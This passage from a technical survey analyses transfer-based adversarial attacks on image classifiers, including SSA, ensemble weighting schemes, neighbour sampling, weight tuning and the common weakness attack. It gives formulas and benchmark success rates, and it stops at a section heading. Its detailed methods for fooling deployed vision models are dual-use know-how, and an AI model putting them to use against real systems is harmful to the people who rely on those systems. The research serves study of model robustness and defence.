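With $\rho = 0.5$, the extra term is one twelfth of $hv$. A larger effect requires the loss to bend more sharply over the wide range that the copies cover. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 130, the factors alone change them by a root mean square of about 38 levels, although much of this is a uniform change in brightness or colour. For PGN's preferred neighbourhood, the root mean square change is 28 levels.

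### What the lemma and the proof establish

Long and colleagues support the design with a lemma, but it only motivates the attack. The lemma states that if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are square matrices of the same size and $B_1$ is invertible, some matrix $C$ satisfies $B_1 C = B_2$. Applied to saliency maps, it implies that a matrix could turn the surrogate's map into the victim's. But the attacker would need the victim's map to calculate $C$, and the surrogate's map may not be invertible. They acknowledge both problems and use random factors instead. SSA also multiplies entry by entry, whereas the lemma uses matrix multiplication.

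Their appendix sets out to prove that the transformation produces diverse saliency maps. It writes the map for a copy as

$$S' = (S + K') \odot M$$

where $K'$ collects the changes that arise because the copy is a different image from the original. The printed expression for $K'$ includes a contribution from the derivative of the inverse DCT, but the inverse DCT is linear, so that contribution is zero. What remains is the change in the surrogate's own gradient between the original and the copy.

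The result shows that a copy's map generally differs from the original's. The theory of simulated models also requires the copy's map to resemble another model's, which the result does not show. The result would also hold for a linear loss, where $K'$ is zero. There, $S' = S \odot M$ still varies from copy to copy, but averaging removes the variation and leaves the plain gradient, so differences between the maps can't be enough to improve transfer.

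### The results in 2022

The experiments give much stronger support for SSA than the mathematics does. Long and colleagues built adversarial examples from 1,000 images on one surrogate at a time and tested them on five other networks. These are the untargeted success rates with Inception v3 as the surrogate, and the last column leaves the surrogate out:

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Average of five victims |
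|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 50.6% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| SSA without momentum | 65.0% | 50.3% | 56.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | 75.0% | 62.7% | 67.5% |
| SSA with momentum | 88.2% | 81.0% | 83.9% |

Adding momentum raised SSA's average by 27 points, so the two techniques work well together. The next-best method, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, averaged 78.3%. SSA with momentum also did best with each of the other three surrogates.

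Long and colleagues combined SSA with momentum and two older image transformations to attack defended models. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, this combination averaged 74.7% over nine defences, compared with 39.0% without SSA and 66.1% with a method called Admix in place of SSA. But with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, the Admix combination was slightly ahead, at 79.0% to 78.2%.

The paper's best-known figure is an average success rate of 95.4% against the same nine defences. That attack used four surrogates at once and combined SSA with momentum and three other image transformations, so the figure doesn't measure SSA alone. The Admix combination reached 89.8% with the same four surrogates, 5.6 points lower.

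### Smooth changes and grain

In 2022, Long and colleagues tested SSA without the frequency domain by removing the DCT and its inverse, so that the random factors multiplied pixels instead of coefficients. The frequency version transferred better with all four surrogates, and the largest gap, with Inception v3, was 15 points. They took this as evidence that the frequency domain captures the essential differences between models.

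A simpler possible explanation is that the two versions distribute the change differently across the image. The DCT preserves the sum of the squared values, so random factors from the same range change the image by the same expected squared amount in both versions. If the image is a plain grey wall with every pixel at 120, and we ignore the added noise, the pixel version multiplies each pixel by its own factor and turns the wall into grain, with values from 60 to 180. In the frequency version, only the zero-frequency coefficient is nonzero, so the wall stays plain and becomes lighter or darker.

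The experiment therefore shows that smooth changes work better than grainy ones of the same total size. It doesn't compare SSA with spatial changes that also keep the picture intact, such as resizing or gentle warping.

The results for block size fit this explanation. Many uses of the DCT, including JPEG compression, first cut the image into blocks of eight by eight pixels. Long and colleagues tried block sizes from eight up to the full 299 pixels and found that larger blocks worked better, and that using the whole image worked best. With small blocks, each block of the grey wall would get its own brightness, creating sharp edges between blocks.

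The added noise and the random factors each improved transfer, and combining them improved it more. The success rate was highest at $\rho = 0.5$ and, on normally trained models, at a noise level of 16. It also rose with the number of copies, quickly at first and slowly beyond 20.

### Attacks that change the picture directly

Most image-transformation attacks work on the pixels, and several of them predate SSA:

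- **DI** (diverse inputs) is the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. It uses one altered image per iteration, so it needs no more gradients than MI-FGSM.
- **TI** (translation invariance) aims to find a perturbation that works when the image shifts. In place of many shifted copies, it blurs the gradient.
- **SI** (scale invariance) is the method, mentioned earlier, that repeatedly halves the pixel values.
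- **Admix** adds a faint picture from another category to the image and then applies SI's scaling.

Two of these, SI and TI, are easy to describe in terms of frequency. Halving every pixel value halves every DCT coefficient, so SI scales all frequencies by the same factor, whereas SSA draws a separate factor for each. TI blurs the gradient, which weakens its high frequencies. SSA's factors average 1 and don't systematically favour low or high frequencies.

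Three more recent attacks make larger or more varied changes. BSR (block shuffle and rotation) cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates them. DeCoWA (deformation-constrained warping attack) stretches and bends the image within limits. L2T (learning to transform) chooses a new combination of transformations as the attack proceeds. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T on the hypothesis that the best transformation changes from one iteration to the next.

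The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also covers these attacks, with MI-FGSM as the default base. The last two columns show averages of the published results for the four vision transformers and the five defences.

| Attack | All 13 | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| TI | 38.8% | 18.5% | 37.7% |
| SI | 47.9% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| DI | 49.6% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
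| Admix | 56.6% | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| DEM | 68.1% | 65.3% | 50.2% |
| SSA | 68.7% | 67.8% | 53.1% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 77.1% | 54.3% |
| DeCoWA | 74.4% | 70.5% | 60.5% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 79.6% | 59.2% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

SSA performs much better than the older transformations except DEM (diversity ensemble method), which comes within a point of it. DEM does little more than average over copies of the image resized by different factors and padded. Four methods that don't use the frequency domain perform clearly better than SSA.

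BSR's advantage over SSA is mostly on vision transformers. On the defences it leads by only about a point, and it does worse on three of the five. DeCoWA has a small lead on transformers and a larger one on defences.

Wang and colleagues suggest that local transformations help more than global ones, which could explain why SSA falls behind BSR and DeCoWA. Each DCT wave spans the whole image, and SSA changes the strength of the waves without moving them. It can make a dog paler or blur its fur slightly, but it can't shift the ears relative to the nose, as warping can. A victim with a different architecture may well combine the parts of an object differently, and using copies with displaced parts may make the perturbation more effective against it.

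The attacks in the benchmark don't all use the same number of gradients, so differences of a few points may partly reflect how much computation each attack uses. DI is the clearest example of an efficient attack, since it gains 11 points over MI-FGSM without extra gradients.

### OPS and the price of more copies

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines averaging over random neighbours with averaging over transformed copies. Its attack, OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation), beats the next-best attack in the table by 15 points.

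In each iteration, OPS draws several random shifts in pixel values of up to 48 levels. It then applies several transformations from a large set to each shifted image. The set contains ordinary image augmentations, SI's scaling, DI's resizing, and chains of up to four of these. OPS averages the gradients of all the transformed images and the unaltered image, then takes a momentum step. With $a$ shifts and $b$ transformations per shifted image, it computes $T(ab + 1)$ gradients over $T$ iterations.

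Guo and colleagues published results for three settings, here with ResNet-18 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Gradients per image | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | not listed | 51.6% | 79.9% |
| DeCoWA | not listed | 56.1% | 79.8% |
| OPS, 5 shifts × 5 transformations | 260 | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| OPS, 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| OPS, 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% | 93.6% |

With 260 gradients, OPS takes slightly more computation than SSA and is only slightly ahead of the best spatial methods. It leads by a large margin only with a thousand gradients or more. The last step multiplies the computation by nine and adds five points on ViT.

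The 91.2% in the benchmark probably comes from one of the settings that need a lot of computation, because OPS beats L2T on ViT by 27 points there. In Guo and colleagues' own tests, the margin was 7 points with the setting that needs the least computation and 25 with the one that needs the most, although they used a different surrogate.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of shifts and the number of transformations separately. For a similar amount of computation, adding shifts worked about as well as adding transformations, and the gains levelled off at around 20 of each. This suggests that once an attack uses many varied copies, their exact type matters less. With little computation the type still mattered, and both DI and DEM did better than OPS for the same running time. Guo and colleagues attribute this to their set containing many transformations that are less effective than DI's,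 so a small sample may include none of the good ones.

Their theory is less informative. It treats the surrogate and the victims as close together in a space of all possible classifiers, where the distance between two classifiers is the difference between their average losses. Two classifiers with equal average loss are at distance zero even if they make completely different mistakes, so a small distance does not guarantee that an altered surrogate behaves like the victim.

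*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) had already studied ways of composing augmentations for transfer. More recently, *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) replaced the sign step in OPS with a multiplier for each pixel that can only fall as the attack proceeds, leaving the number of gradients unchanged.

### Later attacks in the frequency domain

Frequency-based attacks developed after SSA have not outperformed the best spatial ones. FGSRA (frequency-guided sample relevance attack) combines the gradient of the current image with gradients from neighbours in the frequency domain. It averages 68.8% in the benchmark, almost the same as SSA. GRA, which samples its neighbours in pixel space, scores less than a point lower, so sampling in the frequency domain seems to make little difference here.

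MFI (mixed-frequency input) is based on a different theory. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs* that perturbations overfit because they exploit the link between an image's high-frequency components and its label. MFI keeps the image's low-frequency components and replaces the high-frequency ones with those of images from other categories. It then adds noise and applies SI's scaling. With three images from other categories and five scales, it uses 15 copies per iteration.

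When Qian and colleagues tested the components separately, the borrowed waves helped most against normally trained models, while the noise helped most against robust ones. MFI averages 67.8% in the benchmark, about one percentage point less than SSA. It beats SSA on four of the five defences but does worse on all four transformers.

MFI uses the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT. The DCT is reversible, so SSA loses no information by using it. Qian and colleagues argue that the DCT discards high-frequency information, but that loss comes from the rounding step in JPEG compression.

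Other researchers have combined frequency changes with spatial ones. *Improving adversarial transferability through hybrid augmentation* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2024) argues that transformations in a single domain limit the diversity of the simulated models. *Spatial-frequency collaborative adversarial example generation method based on class activation mapping* (Shu, Tu and Liu, 2026) tests one such combination, SFC-CAM. The method divides the image into object and background using a map of the regions that most influence the surrogate's decision. It then resamples the colour channels and rescales blocks in the object region, and masks random frequencies in the background.

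With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Shu and colleagues report these averages over seven models, including the surrogate and three adversarially trained networks:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Frequency part of SFC-CAM alone | 61.9% |
| Spatial part of SFC-CAM alone | 65.7% |
| SSA | 71.2% |
| SFC-CAM | 81.6% |

The combination beats either part by at least 16 points, which supports the case for mixing different kinds of change. The spatial part is the stronger of the two. However, the advantage over SSA almost disappears when the attacker uses four surrogate networks together, with SFC-CAM averaging 91.3% and SSA 90.8%. Real surrogates may already supply most of the variety that the extra transformations were meant to simulate.

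### Frequencies or varied copies?

The most direct challenge to the frequency explanation comes from an attack that averages over noisy copies of an image and uses no DCT. In *Exploiting Pre-Trained Models and Low-Frequency Preference for Cost-Effective Transfer-based Attack*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as the surrogate. They gave SSA and the other rival attacks the same surrogate and loss to make the comparison fair. With noise alone, their attack fooled ResNet-50 on 68.6% of images and a ViT on 57.5%. SSA fooled them on 53.2% and 35.5%, and on ResNet-50 it did slightly worse than single-step FGSM.

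The two attacks took about the same time, roughly five seconds per image. But Fan and colleagues chose a noise level of 1.0 for their own attack, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, while SSA's was 0.063. They ran SSA with the settings from its original paper, where the surrogates were ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The noise attack also averages the signs of the gradients instead of the gradients themselves. With one of those ordinary classifiers, Inception v3, as the surrogate, the difference was small: 90.4% to 87.6% on Inception v4 and 83.4% to 81.4% on ResNet-152.

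Fan and colleagues also explain their results in terms of frequency, but they mean how rapidly the loss rises and falls as the whole input image changes. In their account, different models share the slow variations in the loss but not the fast ones, and averaging over noise removes the fast ones. For example, averaging $\sin(\omega x)$ over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ multiplies it by $e^{-\omega^2 s^2/2}$. With $s = 0.3$, $\sin(x)$ keeps 96% of its amplitude and $\sin(10x)$ keeps about 1%. This smoothing doesn't depend on the image's spatial frequencies, so any attack that averages over a suitable neighbourhood, including SSA, can benefit from it.

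The choice of neighbourhood still makes a large difference. SSA uses about as many gradients as VMI-FGSM and MEF, but its benchmark average is 16 points above VMI-FGSM's and 9 points below MEF's. VMI-FGSM and MEF both sample neighbours in pixel space, so neither the number of gradients nor the domain explains the ranking.

Raising $\rho$ above 0.5 makes SSA's copies more diverse but lowers its success rate, probably because the surrogate's gradient for a badly distorted copy is less relevant to the original picture. The evidence best supports the view that copies should differ substantially from one another but keep the content recognisable. Rescaling frequencies is a convenient way to do this and works better than rescaling pixels, but warping, block shuffling and mixed transformations work at least as well as rescaling frequencies. SSA is easy to add to other attacks, as in SSA-CWA, because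 it only changes how they compute the gradient.

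## How can gradients be weighted to improve transfer?

SSA gives every transformed copy the same weight when it averages their gradients. Other attacks use unequal weights, which they assign to surrogates, nearby points, pixels or layers of the network. With several surrogates or nearby points, the attacker has several gradients $g_i$ and, leaving momentum aside, steps in the direction

$$\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_i w_i g_i\right)$$

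Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the sign of the weighted sum unchanged. Positive weights can change the step only at pixels where the gradients differ in sign.

Surrogate models' gradients often differ in sign. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, compared the signs of several ImageNet models' gradients on one image and found extremely low cosine similarities. For signs, the cosine equals the share of pixel values where two models agree minus the share where they disagree, so a cosine near zero means they disagree on about half.

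### Averaging the surrogates' outputs

An ensemble attack needs a single loss, so it has to combine the outputs of its $n$ surrogates. Let $p_k$ be the probability that surrogate $k$ gives the correct label, $l_k$ its logits and $J_k$ its loss. There are three standard rules:

| What the attack averages | Combined loss |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | $-\log \sum_k w_k p_k$ |
| Logits | $-\log \operatorname{softmax}\left(\sum_k w_k l_k\right)_y$ |
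| Losses | $\sum_k w_k J_k$ |

Liu and colleagues used the first rule. Dong and colleagues proposed the other two and found that averaging logits worked best. Both groups set every $w_k$ to $1/n$.

Even with equal $w_k$, the rules weight the surrogates differently. This is easiest to see with only two labels. Each surrogate's prediction then depends on its margin, the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one, and the attack tries to lower the margins. Suppose that surrogate A still gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, while the attack has already fooled surrogate B, which gives it 0.05. Differentiating the three losses shows how much weight each margin receives:

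| What the attack averages | Weight proportional to | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | $1 - p_k$ | 17% | 83% |
| Probabilities | $p_k(1 - p_k)$ | 77% | 23% |
| Logits | the same for both | 50% | 50% |

Averaging losses puts most of the weight on the surrogate that the attack has already fooled. Averaging probabilities favours surrogate A in this example, but it would give almost no weight to a surrogate that assigned 99.9% probability to the correct label. Averaging logits avoids both problems, which may be why it worked best.

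### Why scale matters

Surrogates with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because some have larger gradients. Suppose one surrogate's gradient for two pixels is (6, 2) and another's is (−1, 0). The sum is (5, 2), so the attack raises both pixels. Scaled to unit length, the gradients are about (0.95, 0.32) and (−1, 0). Their sum is about (−0.05, 0.32), so the attack now lowers the first pixel and still raises the second.

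MI-FGSM also divides by the size of the gradient, but only after the ensemble has combined its surrogates, so the division doesn't change their relative influence. A surrogate's gradient may be large only because its logits are large. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would not change any label it predicts, but would give it ten times the influence in an average of logits.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, observed this kind of imbalance with four vision transformers. When they used equal weights, the surrogate with the largest loss was fooled almost every time, while two with small losses were fooled less than 80% of the time. They therefore gave each surrogate a weight that depends on its current loss $L_i$:

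$$w_i = \frac{(L_{\max}/L_i)^b}{\sum_j (L_{\max}/L_j)^b}$$

With $b = 1$ and losses of 8 and 2, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so both weighted losses equal 1.6. The weighting made the losses more even and raised the success rate on the surrogates that had been hardest to fool. These results were measured on the surrogates, so they don't show whether the weighting improves transfer. The full attack beat the best earlier method by 15.3 points on convolutional networks, but it also randomises parts of the surrogates and takes larger steps.

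### SVRE and AdaEA reduce disagreement

SVRE (stochastic variance reduced ensemble), the attack by Xiong and colleagues, treats differences between the surrogates' gradients as noise. In each iteration, it computes the ensemble gradient $g^{ens}$ at the current image $x_t$ and then takes a series of trial steps. For each trial step, it picks one surrogate $k$ at random and computes

$$\tilde g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \left(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\right)$$

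where $\tilde x$ is the trial image. The bracket is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the ensemble's at the start of the iteration. Subtracting it leaves the ensemble gradient plus whatever has changed in surrogate $k$'s gradient since then.

The two gradients in the earlier example average (2.5, 1). Suppose SVRE picks the second surrogate and its gradient has changed from (−1, 0) to (−1.5, 0.5). The corrected gradient is (2, 1.5), so the trial step raises the first pixel, although the second surrogate alone would have lowered it. The correction does not rescale the surrogates' gradients, so the larger one still dominates $g^{ens}$. After the last trial step, SVRE adds the accumulated gradients to the main momentum total and moves the real image.

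With momentum and three surrogates, SVRE fooled a fourth network 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 84.1% for plain averaging. SVRE also needs much more computation. With four surrogates and 16 trial steps, each iteration takes 36 gradients instead of 4. To check whether the extra computation explained the gain, Xiong and colleagues ran plain averaging for more iterations, up to the same total of 360 gradients. Its success rate gradually fell.

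That means the number of gradients can't fully explain SVRE's advantage, but extra iterations are a poor use of computation. SVRE accumulates gradients from 16 different trial images, so part of its advantage may come from sampling nearby points, as PGN does. A fairer baseline would be a plain ensemble that used the same amount of computation to sample nearby points.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, introduced AdaEA, which gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the others. It takes a trial step with each surrogate's gradient $g_i$ alone and measures the losses of all the surrogates on the resulting image:

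$$r_i = \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} \frac{J_k(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_i))}{J_k(x_t + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(g_k))}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Each fraction compares the loss that surrogate $i$'s gradient causes on surrogate $k$ with the loss that $k$'s own gradient causes. A larger factor $\beta$ makes the weights differ more. With two surrogates, fractions of 0.8 and 0.6 give weights of 55% and 45% if $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 10$, the value Chen, Yin and colleagues chose, the weights are 88% and 12%.

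AdaEA also filters the ensemble gradient where the surrogates disagree. At each pixel, it treats the three colour values of each surrogate's gradient as a vector and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of surrogates. If the average is −0.3 or lower, it sets the ensemble gradient there to zero. With four surrogates the average can't fall below −1/3, so the filter removes only pixels where the gradients, scaled to the same length, almost cancel out. The threshold was tuned with two surrogates, for which the average can fall to −1.

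When Chen, Yin and colleagues tested AdaEA's two parts separately, attacks succeeded 27.3% of the time with plain averaging, 39.8% with the weights alone, 42.4% with the filter alone and 44.8% with both. The filter improved the success rate slightly more than the weights did, and their gains partly overlap. AdaEA beat plain averaging by 18.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 3 on ImageNet, so the gain also depends on the images.

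### SMER keeps the differences

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that SVRE and AdaEA remove useful differences between surrogates. Their attack, SMER (stochastic mini-batch black-box attack with ensemble reweighing), also takes trial steps with one surrogate at a time, but without SVRE's correction. It goes through all the surrogates in random order before repeating any. It divides each surrogate's gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total, so differences in scale between gradients don't affect the sum. For example, the gradients (6, 2) and (−1, 0) become (0.75, 0.25) and (−1, 0), and their sum is (−0.25, 0.25).

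SMER learns a weight $\omega_i$ for each surrogate's logits. After computing each trial gradient, it adjusts the weights to increase the reward

$$R = J\left(\sum_i \omega_i f_i(\tilde x), y\right)$$

where $f_i$ gives surrogate $i$'s logits. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but in practice it is gradient descent on $-\ln R$. The reward rises if the weights shift towards surrogates that the attack has already fooled, whereas Cao and colleagues shift weight towards surrogates with low losses.

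The learned weights may matter little in the full attack. Each trial step uses one surrogate, and dividing the gradient by its size cancels most of the effect of multiplying the surrogate's logits by $\omega_i$. With two labels, the cancellation would be complete. In their ablation, Tang and colleagues added the learned weights to an ordinary ensemble, then added the single-surrogate steps. Both additions helped, but the researchers did not test the single-surrogate steps without the weights.

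All four ensemble attacks in the comparison use MI-FGSM as the base. The first column of results shows attacks on three adversarially trained networks, with four convolutional networks as surrogates. The other two columns use two convolutional networks and two vision transformers as surrogates.

| Attack | Adversarially trained | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 44.0% | 81.8% | 78.5% |
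| SVRE | 54.2% | 85.4% | 74.8% |
| AdaEA | 37.0% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| SMER | 62.1% | 90.8% | 88.4% |

Reducing disagreement gave mixed results. SVRE did worse than plain averaging on transformers, and AdaEA did worse on adversarially trained networks. SMER computes 16 image gradients per iteration and SVRE computes 36, so extra computation doesn't explain SMER's lead over SVRE. Plain averaging computes only four, so comparing SMER with it is less fair.

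*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* gives a theoretical reason for the mixed results. It shows that an ensemble benefits from surrogates that produce strong attacks and from surrogates whose predictions vary, but that maximising both at once is hard. CWA, the subject of the next section, prioritises agreement between surrogates.

Weighting gradients can't add information that none of the surrogates has. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen, Yin and colleagues, AdaEA raised the success rate of attacks from three convolutional surrogates against transformers from 10.8% to 13.6%, while an equally weighted ensemble of two convolutional networks and two transformers reached 24.4%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) combines gradients from the regions that surrogates focus on with gradients from the rest of the image. Its attack was also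 notably less successful against transformers when every surrogate was convolutional.

### Weighting nearby points

The time and hardware needed to compute gradients on many surrogates limit the practical use of ensemble attacks, as *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) points out. The remaining methods work with a single surrogate.

VMI-FGSM, which stands for variance tuning MI-FGSM, corrects the gradient using the average gradient $\bar g(x)$ of random points around the image. The correction is

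$$V(x) = \bar g(x) - \nabla J(x, y)$$

Despite the name, this is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. Wang and colleagues print the method with the correction calculated at the current image. In that case $\nabla J(x_t, y)$ cancels out and the attack simply follows the neighbours' average. Xiong and colleagues describe the method as using the correction from the previous iteration, which gives

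$$\nabla J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1}) = \bar g(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla J(x_t, y) - \nabla J(x_{t-1}, y)\right]$$

VMI-FGSM's formula has the same form as SVRE's. Both start with an average gradient from an earlier point and add the change in a single gradient since then. SVRE averages over surrogate models, while VMI-FGSM averages over neighbouring inputs.

GRA (gradient relevance attack) lets the weight depend on how well the current gradient matches its neighbours' average:

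$$g = s\,\nabla J(x_t, y) + (1 - s)\,\bar g(x_t)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two gradients on the right. If $s$ is 0.2, the current gradient gets 20% of the weight and the average gets 80%. If $s$ is close to 1, the two gradients point in almost the same direction, so the weighting makes little difference. GRA therefore stays close to neighbour averaging in both cases. It also takes smaller steps at pixels where the sign keeps changing between iterations.

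### Weighting pixels

The sign step moves a pixel by the same amount whether its gradient is large or tiny. Staircase weights restore some of the difference:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\, W_t \odot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\right\}$$

The method sorts pixels into groups by the size of their gradients and gives groups with larger gradients larger weights in $W_t$. A tiny gradient is more likely to have the opposite sign in the victim model, so it makes sense to rely on it less.

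The perturbation limit reduces the benefit of weighting. Suppose the pixels are split into four equal groups with weights of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and every pixel keeps its group and direction for ten steps of 1.6 levels. The lower two groups end up 4 and 12 levels from the original. The upper two would move 20 and 28 levels, but the limit stops both at 16. The average change is then 12 levels, compared with 16 for the ordinary sign step.

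AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign with a smooth function and adapts the step size, also shows little benefit from varying the step by pixel. It averages 36.3% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, two percentage points below MI-FGSM.

### Weighting layers

The skip gradient method changes how the gradient passes backwards through the surrogate. It applies to networks such as ResNets, in which each block computes a function $f_i$ of its input and adds the result to that input:

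$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_i(z_i)$$

The addition of $z_i$ is the skip connection. In the one-dimensional case, the derivative of the block is $1 + f_i'(z_i)$. The attack uses

$$1 + \gamma f_i'(z_i), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

instead, which favours the gradient that comes through the skip connection. The effect compounds from block to block. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the part of the gradient that passes through the functions of three blocks shrinks to an eighth, while the part that uses only skip connections keeps its full size. The surrogate's predictions stay the same because the method leaves the forward calculation alone.

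The skip gradient method is based on the idea that gradients through skip connections transfer better, so it can't use VGG-16, which has no skip connections, as a surrogate. BPA (backward propagation attack) instead changes how gradients pass through ReLU and max-pooling. ReLU sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradients, so BPA substitutes the derivative of a smoother function. It does the same for max-pooling, which normally passes the gradient only to the largest value in each group. BPA averages 66.5% in the benchmark, 20 points more than the skip gradient method, which suggests that changing other parts of the backward calculation can also improve transfer.

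### Adversarial weight tuning

The "weight" in adversarial weight tuning (AWT) is a parameter of the surrogate, not a factor that multiplies a gradient. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, adjust the surrogate's parameters $\theta$ during the attack. At each iteration, they calculate the loss on the adversarial image and the clean image together:

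$$L(\theta) = J(x_t, y; \theta) + J(x, y; \theta)$$

They then make two changes:

1. They move the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises this loss, giving temporary parameters $\hat\theta = \theta + b\,\nabla L(\theta)$.
2. They calculate the gradient at $\hat\theta$ and use it to lower the loss from the original parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - c\,\nabla L(\hat\theta)$.

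Here $b$ is 0.005 and $c$ is 0.002. The surrogate thus learns to classify the current adversarial image correctly while the attack keeps changing that image to fool it. After the attack, AWT restores the original parameters.

In the theory behind AWT, the victim model is the surrogate with slightly different parameters, and a change to the input can reproduce the effect of that small difference. But if the difference is small enough, the two models' outputs will be almost the same without any change to the input. The result has little bearing on a separately trained victim and none on one with a different architecture.

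AWT still samples neighbours, running the same procedure as PGN after each adjustment to the surrogate. It also needs two parameter gradients per iteration and a separate version of the surrogate for every image.

### Which benchmark comparisons are fair?

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers all five of these single-surrogate methods. The table pairs each with the attack it most closely modifies.

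| Method | Average of all 13 | Closest baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase weights | 31.4% | Iterative FGSM, 27.7% | 3.7 |
| Skip gradient method | 46.5% | MI-FGSM, 38.3% | 8.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | MI-FGSM, 38.3% | 14.4 |
| GRA | 67.9% | VMI-FGSM, 52.7% | 15.2 |
| AWT | 74.4% | PGN, 70.6% | 3.8 |

The skip gradient result is the easiest to interpret because the method uses MI-FGSM's update and the same number of gradients. The comparison for staircase weights is also fair if the baseline is iterative FGSM. The staircase formula has no momentum, so comparing it with MI-FGSM would make the weights look harmful when they help slightly.

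VMI-FGSM's gain is less impressive given that it computes about twenty times as many gradients, and that SSA and MEF both do better with a similar number. GRA's step sizes, as well as its relevance weight, may contribute to its lead over VMI-FGSM, and the two attacks may also sample neighbourhoods of different sizes.

PGN already provides 32 of the 36 points that AWT appears to gain over MI-FGSM. In the tests by Chen, Feng and colleagues, AWT's advantage over PGN varied widely. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, AWT fooled a ViT 59.0% of the time and PGN 49.2%. With ResNet-101, their success rates on Inception v4 were almost equal, at 82.4% and 82.1%.

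Chen, Feng and colleagues also added the parameter tuning to other attacks, without the neighbour sampling. The tuning raised SI's success rate on Inception v4 from 39.3% to 58.2% and DI's from 43.3% to 48.5%. It therefore helps by itself, but it adds less to an attack as strong as PGN.

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within the same category and reporting how much computation each attack uses. Comparisons within a category can still be misleading. For example, AWT and the skip gradient method are both in the "model-related" category and are 28 points apart, but only AWT samples neighbours.

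## How do the common weakness attack and SSA-CWA work?

Like other ensemble attacks, the common weakness attack (CWA) looks for an image on which the surrogates' combined loss is high, but it also tries to find one where every surrogate's loss is flat and near its peak. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness of the models, and they expect models outside the ensemble to share it. SSA-CWA follows the same procedure but computes its gradients with SSA.

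### Two aims from one formula

For each possible victim $i$, let $p_i$ be the local maximum of its loss $J_i$ that is nearest to the adversarial image $x$. A second-order Taylor expansion around that peak gives

$$J_i(x) \approx J_i(p_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x - p_i)^\top H_i\,(x - p_i)$$

The first-order term is zero because the slope at a smooth peak is zero. The matrix $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of $-J_i$ at $p_i$, so it measures how sharply the loss falls away from the peak. Chen and colleagues minimise the negative of the loss, so their equivalent version has a plus sign.

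With a single pixel, the formula gives a loss that is $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$ below the maximum for an image at distance $d$ from a peak with curvature $h$. At a distance of 0.2, this shortfall is 0.2 if the curvature is 10, but only 0.02 if the curvature is 1. Moving closer to the peak also reduces the shortfall. With the curvature still at 10, halving the distance to 0.1 reduces it from 0.2 to 0.05.

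Higher peaks would also help the attacker, but Chen and colleagues do not try to increase $J_i(p_i)$, citing proofs that the local optima of neural networks are nearly as good as the global optimum. Those proofs concern a network's parameters during training and may not apply to the pixels of an image.

Reducing the quadratic term directly would require third derivatives. Chen and colleagues therefore prove an upper bound, their Theorem 3.1, that separates curvature from distance:

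$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\|H_i\|_F\right]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible victims, and $\|H_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $H_i$. The bound suggests that an attack can reduce curvature and distance separately. Calculating either one takes a lot of computation, since $H_i$ has about 22.7 billion entries for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and finding each $p_i$ would take a separate attack. CWA uses ordinary gradients to approximate both reductions.

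### A step backwards for flatness

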